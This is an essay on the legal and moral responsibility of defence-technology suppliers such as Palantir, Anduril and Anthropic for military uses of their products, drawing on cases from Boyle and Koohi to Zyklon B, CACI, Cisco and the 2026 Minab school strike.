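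The reply is that the military can come to depend on a product. Anthropic's partnership with the Pentagon was once exclusive, and a sole supplier that withdraws during an operation has something close to a veto. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a serious point about sudden withdrawal, but it is less persuasive about limits that a company announces before anyone signs, since the buyer can plan around them. The Pentagon kept using Claude within Anthropic's terms after the break, and offered senior leaders extensions beyond the six-month phase-out. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers backed Anthropic in the appeals court, so not everyone who has run the armed forces shares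 Luckey's fear.

Luckey speaks of "legislators and elected leaders" as if they always agreed. In the Anthropic case, the executive acted and a judge found that the law it cited gave it no such power. The January memo on autonomous weapons also came from the Pentagon, not Congress. So a supplier that obeys the Pentagon may be obeying one branch of government against the others. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* reports that Luckey, on X, cited President Truman's order to nationalise the railroads as evidence of what government may do to companies. Truman is an awkward example, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

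Luckey's best answer is that Congress and the courts exist to deal with an executive branch that goes too far, and that a company's chief executive has no better claim than the president to speak for Congress. The appeals court gives him some support. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under a law that Congress passed in 2018. Luckey is mostly right. A company that doubts whether an order is lawful is entitled to go to court or decline the work, but not to run the operation differently. But he then has to accept that doubt as a respectable reason for declining, and his remarks about "corporatocracy" leave little room for that.

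Luckey's argument is harder to apply to mass surveillance than to weapons. The people under surveillance would be American voters, and a government that can watch its opponents closely can make it harder for them to organise and win elections. If the reason to defer to elected leaders is that voters can remove them, a supplier has some reason not to help those leaders weaken the voters.

People under attack, by contrast, have no vote in the attacking state. An election gives American leaders authority over American forces, but it gives an Iranian family no reason to accept being bombed. Luckey could reply that the family has no vote at Anthropic either, so moving the decision from Washington to a company in San Francisco would not represent them. He would be right, and their lack of a vote is therefore not an argument for corporate control. But elections still cannot justify a strike to the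 people it hits. Only the reasons for the strike and the limits set by the law of armed conflict can do that, and a supplier can see as well as anyone else when those are missing.

Even if elected leaders have every right to decide how weapons are used, people who knowingly help with a wrong share responsibility for it, as the engineers did in the hypothetical strike on the apartment building. The usual defence is that a manufacturer is too far from the fighting to know where each shell will land. Luckey has described Anduril as much closer. He told the Hoover Institution that it sends staff "all the way forward" to change features on its systems, and that it had more people in the Middle East than before the conflict there began. In the early days of Russia's full-scale invasion, he went to Kyiv himself to train people on Anduril's systems.

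Luckey could fairly reply that working close to the fighting produces better weapons. An engineer who sees a system misidentify trucks can fix it that week, and a supplier that stayed away to avoid blame might cause more deaths. Many of Anduril's staff in Ukraine were presumably helping people defend their homes, which deserves praise. But if they can be credited for what they knew and did, they can also be blamed for it. Whether such help could make them criminally liable is a separate legal question.

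Luckey does have a limit. When Axios asked what he wouldn't build, he said he would "definitely" build nuclear weapons but not biological ones. *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile essay in Current Affairs, reproduces the exchange. A treaty and American law both prohibit biological weapons, so his refusal barely conflicts with his view that elected leaders should decide how weapons are used. It would be more revealing to know what he would do if the law changed.

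### Does Anduril only follow policy?

Luckey's argument depends on the government setting policy and the supplier carrying it out. Project Meridian, the 120-day Pentagon study he is helping to lead, blurs those roles. The obvious criticism is that he will advise on which weapons the country needs while his company sells weapons.

Luckey's views on future warfare match Anduril's products fairly well. He told the Hoover Institution that the US Navy needs about a thousand ships instead of 300, and that only automation can make this possible because the country will never find the crews. Anduril sells autonomous vessels and the software that coordinates them. He may be right about the ships, and he probably went into the business because he believed something like this. But a sincere adviser can still be biased, and anyone in his position would find it hard to notice evidence that the Navy should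 buy something else.

Luckey is open about the financial incentives companies face. Asked in the same interview whether a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget was too big, he said he couldn't say so because he might then get less of it. He also said a private company should not research biological weapons and sell the defences, because sooner or later "someone is gonna follow the incentive". On AI weapons, he told the audience, "Don't trust me," and said to ask the people in the military who have to use them.

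That was good advice in May, but it works less well now that the military is asking him. Anduril's business model is a better defence. The company develops products with its own money and says it earns more by making them cheaper, whereas traditional contractors often get their costs back plus a fee. This gives Anduril a reason to save the taxpayer money on each weapon, but not to recommend fewer weapons or another firm's. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the study's advice and excluding Luckey from work on anything that Anduril sells.

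The same business model means Anduril often acts before the government has decided anything. Luckey says Anduril spent $900 million of its own money on the Fury and its factory, then beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to the contract. The Air Force chose the winner, but from options that companies had created.

Anduril also has an interest in which other countries may buy its weapons. In June its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, reportedly urged looser export controls, the rules on which weapons and technology American firms may sell abroad. This fits Luckey's view that the United States should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store", arming countries that are willing to defend themselves so that Americans need not die for them. He called the argument that the country should tightly control its weapons "a reasonable critique", but he thinks voters will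 no longer support another large ground war on another country's behalf. The policy has attractions and would be very good for Anduril, but it would give governments that American voters cannot remove more decisions about how American weapons are used.

Strictly speaking, none of this breaks Luckey's rule. He has only promised to sell where the government allows, and a company can ask for a change in the export rules while obeying them. He opposes executives having "de facto control" of foreign policy, and lobbying gives them influence, not control. But Anthropic can use the same defence, because it asked the Pentagon to accept two limits and the Pentagon was free to refuse, which it did.

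## Does the law leave responsibility with states alone?

The law supports Karp and Luckey more than their critics usually admit. International humanitarian law places most of its duties on states, and a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. The United States accepted this rule, along with a duty to compensate for violations, when it joined the Hague Convention of 1907. States must also train their troops in the law and prosecute serious war crimes. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, requires governments to check that a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. None of these treaties places the same duties on weapons makers.

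A government that buys targeting software keeps all of its own responsibility, but it doesn't take on everyone else's. International law treats individual guilt separately from state responsibility, and a court can find both in the same attack.

### Why American courts shield military suppliers

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

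In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have matched them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment means trading safety against combat performance, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice.

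This is close to Luckey's own argument, but it protects Anduril less than one might expect. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards, the supplier has no defence, because the government never chose that feature. The more a company like Anduril decides for itself before the government buys, the harder it is to say that the government approved the detail that failed. The same problem arises with software that a company updates every few weeks.

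Koohi v. United States (1992) is closer to Palantir's work. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Victims' families sued the US government and several companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, alleging that the system was defective.

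The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed both claims. Congress had kept the government immune from suits over wartime combat, and the judges thought this immunity also covered undeclared hostilities. They reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the military directs authorised force. Letting the families sue the manufacturers would have created that duty indirectly. The judges applied the same reasoning even though the crew had misidentified its target.

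The judges therefore never decided whether Aegis was defective. A Navy inquiry had found that the system correctly recorded the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending, so the companies might have won at trial, but the families could not get one. In 1996, eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. A government did eventually answer for the deaths, though it never admitted legal liability.

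Koohi is good evidence that only governments are liable in American damages suits over authorised attacks, but it has no bearing on criminal law.

### Zyklon B and complicity

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm. The firm distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS used to murder people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the gas had killed citizens of Allied countries, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what the SS was doing with it.

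Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that supplied Zyklon B to concentration camps, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, said they thought the gas was for disinfection. The court did not believe them, and the British hanged both. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, apparently because he had no influence over the deliveries.

Tesch sold a lawful product to his own government and had no authority over the camps, but he was convicted because he knew how the product was being used there. The crime was so extreme that the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a supplier who merely had suspicions, and nothing in the work of Palantir or Anduril resembles that crime. But the case does show that selling to a state is not a defence in itself. Dutch courts reached a similar result this century in the case of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq the main ingredient of the mustard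 gas it used in the 1980s. They convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to more than 16 years in prison, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not show he knew of any genocidal intent.

How much a supplier must know or want depends on the court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia generally convicted people who gave substantial help to a crime and knew that they were helping. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), seems to require more. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who assist a crime, including by "providing the means", if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about whether a seller who wants only the money, but is certain what the buyer will do, has that purpose. If such a seller does not, Tesch might have had a defence under the Statute. Prosecutors could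 also try Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

The ICC tries individuals, so an executive can be a defendant there but a company cannot. It can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. A state outside the court can also accept its jurisdiction, and the UN Security Council can refer a case. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. Palestine is, so an American executive could in theory face charges for helping with crimes in Gaza. The US government rejects the court's claim to try Americans.

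American prosecutors can charge Americans with war crimes under a 1996 law, wherever the crimes happened. But they work for the same executive branch that orders military strikes, so they seem very unlikely to charge a supplier over an attack the president defends.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict and Cisco

For a while, civil court seemed to offer victims a better chance. CACI, an American contractor, supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American personnel tortured detainees in 2003. Three former detainees sued in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts over violations of international law. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Just Security reports that the jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive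 damages, a total of $42 million.

An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. According to an analysis published by the law-firm directory Chambers and Partners, contractors can no longer assume they share the government's immunity and will have to prove that the government specifically authorised what they did.

The victory lasted five months, until the Supreme Court ruled for the technology company Cisco in a separate case on 23 June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, had sued Cisco and its executives, alleging that the company had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports that the Court ruled six to three that courts may not create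 new rights to sue under the 1789 statute, and eight to one that a separate law on torture doesn't cover people who aid and abet torture.

On 28 August the appeals court applied this ruling to CACI, reversed the verdict and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the three men, said the jury had believed them and called this "the most important part of the case", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represents the men. The case against Cisco is not quite finished, because the plaintiffs are now asking the trial court to hear claims under state law instead, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

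Both companies won on grounds other than whether their conduct was acceptable. The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress, not judges, should create rights to sue over international wrongs. Congress could therefore pass a law letting foreign victims sue a supplier. Luckey should not object to such a law, since he thinks elected leaders should make these decisions. Until one passes, *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) seems right that companies no longer have much fear of these suits in American federal courts.

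### What companies should do anyway

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, require a company to respect human rights whether or not the state meets its own duties. This conflicts with the idea that a company may leave these matters to its government. The company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through its customers. To do this, it should carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking who might suffer from its products, acting on what it finds, following up and reporting publicly. If a customer goes on committing abuses, the company should use whatever influence it has to stop them, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

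The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue Palantir for ignoring them. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive to make parts of this approach binding on very large companies. Lawmakers exempted the distribution of weapons and other export-controlled goods once a government has approved the export, which roughly matches Karp's and Luckey's view of arms sales.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, published a guide for businesses in 2006. The guide has no legal force, but much of what it describes is binding law. Managers and employees whose work is closely linked to an armed conflict must obey humanitarian law, and they can be prosecuted for war crimes or for complicity in them. According to the guide, civilians who take a direct part in the fighting also lose their protection from attack while they do so. Ordinary factory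 work doesn't count as taking a direct part, but an engineer who adjusts a targeting system for a particular strike might be doing so. This could matter to the staff whom Anduril sends "all the way forward".

### Albanese's report on Palantir

Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council and doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. In mid-2025 she published a report on companies that she says profit from Israel's occupation and from genocide in Gaza. She wrote that there were reasonable grounds to believe Palantir had supplied Israel with predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software quickly, and its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which combines battlefield data for automated decision-making.

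She also claimed that Palantir's leaders had the state of mind that complicity requires. She cited the January 2024 partnership with Israel's defence ministry, a board meeting the company held in Tel Aviv in solidarity, and Karp's "mostly terrorists" reply to the protester. In her view, these indicate "executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force.

The evidence does not establish that Palantir's leaders aided a crime. The meeting and the partnership show that they wanted to help Israel fight, which they had never hidden. Helping with a war is not the same as helping with a crime committed in it, and prosecutors would need to identify a particular attack and prove both that it was criminal and that Palantir's software made a substantial difference to it. Karp's admission about the dead is more damaging, but lawful attacks sometimes kill civilians, and he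 did not say that he knew of any unlawful attack.

The same report discusses Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate lists of targets. In response to charges about them, Palantir has said that both predate its partnership with the ministry and that it has no relationship to either, but that it is proud to support other Israeli defence work. Albanese did not show that this specific denial was false, but it covers only those two programs. Palantir has not said publicly what its software does for the Israeli military, so outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss the accusation. The US government sanctioned Albanese in July 2025, partly over her campaign against American companies, but the sanctions did not settle the facts.

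### The invented strike again

In the hypothetical strike, the engineers hid from the officer that their program often mistook crowded houses for storage buildings. If he took feasible precautions, he committed no war crime. Because complicity requires a crime by someone else, the engineers' deception would then protect them from that charge.

Criminal law offers a partial remedy for this unattractive result. Someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime can be guilty of it as if they had committed it themselves. But a prosecutor would have to show that the engineers meant civilians to die or knew that they would. That would not cover these engineers, who were thinking about the contract and knew only that there was a serious risk.

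The families would probably fail in an American civil court as well. The company could not use the Boyle defence, because it hid a danger that the buyer didn't know about, but Koohi would still bar the claim because the bomb was authorised force in combat. If the US government had been the buyer, it could sue the company for fraud and recover three times its losses, but the money would go to the Treasury rather than the families.

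Now suppose that the same error recurs in several strikes. The commander learns how often the program is wrong, but orders his officers to stop checking its suggestions because checks slow them down. The company's engineers know all this and keep the system running. The commander may now be guilty of launching indiscriminate attacks, and the engineers are knowingly giving him substantial help. That could be enough to make them liable under the knowledge test, but it might not be under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, since they would prefer that the bombs hit weapons stores.

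Karp's comparison with a rifle does not work well here. A rifle maker who later reads about a massacre cannot take back the rifle, and what he learns doesn't make the sale a crime. But a company that maintains targeting software helps again with every update, so what it has learned since the sale counts in judging that help. Switching off a system in the middle of a war can get soldiers killed, as Luckey would point out, but the company could first tell the commander's superiors, repair the fault or disable only the feature that causes it.

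### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final death toll of 156, including 120 pupils, but a July letter from US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 deaths.

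The military's preliminary finding was that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated them for about a decade. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

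Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The State Department said the report was not credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

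The role of software is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in the campaign. Anthropic's Claude was running inside that system. This does not show that either program put the school on a target list. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound probably came from a target list analysts had built over decades, and that the mistake was human.

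According to Crust News' summary, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed "an overreliance on AI", flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The summary doesn't name a program or explain what the overreliance was. It might mean that software recommended the school, officers trusted a machine to catch errors it was never designed to catch, or targets arrived faster than people could check them. These would have very different implications for a supplier, so it would be wrong to assume one of them and blame Palantir for it.

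Investigators would first need the system's logs, to see whether the school's coordinates passed through Maven and whether the program ranked the site, suggested a weapon or only displayed it on a map. They would need to know whether users could see the age of the underlying imagery, which was seven years old by one account. If not, they should ask who made that decision, and whether the company knew that the database was unreliable and told the Pentagon. The US Government Accountability Office had criticised the database in 2020, so the government had been warned. Investigators would also need to know whether any company employees were helping to run the system that morning.

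If a government database listed the school wrongly and the software passed the entry on unchanged, a supplier would have a strong legal defence and probably a good moral one. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places responsibility on the Pentagon, and the public evidence mostly supports that view. The supplier's defence would be weaker if its engineers had known that the program presented outdated entries as current, but no published evidence shows that they knew.
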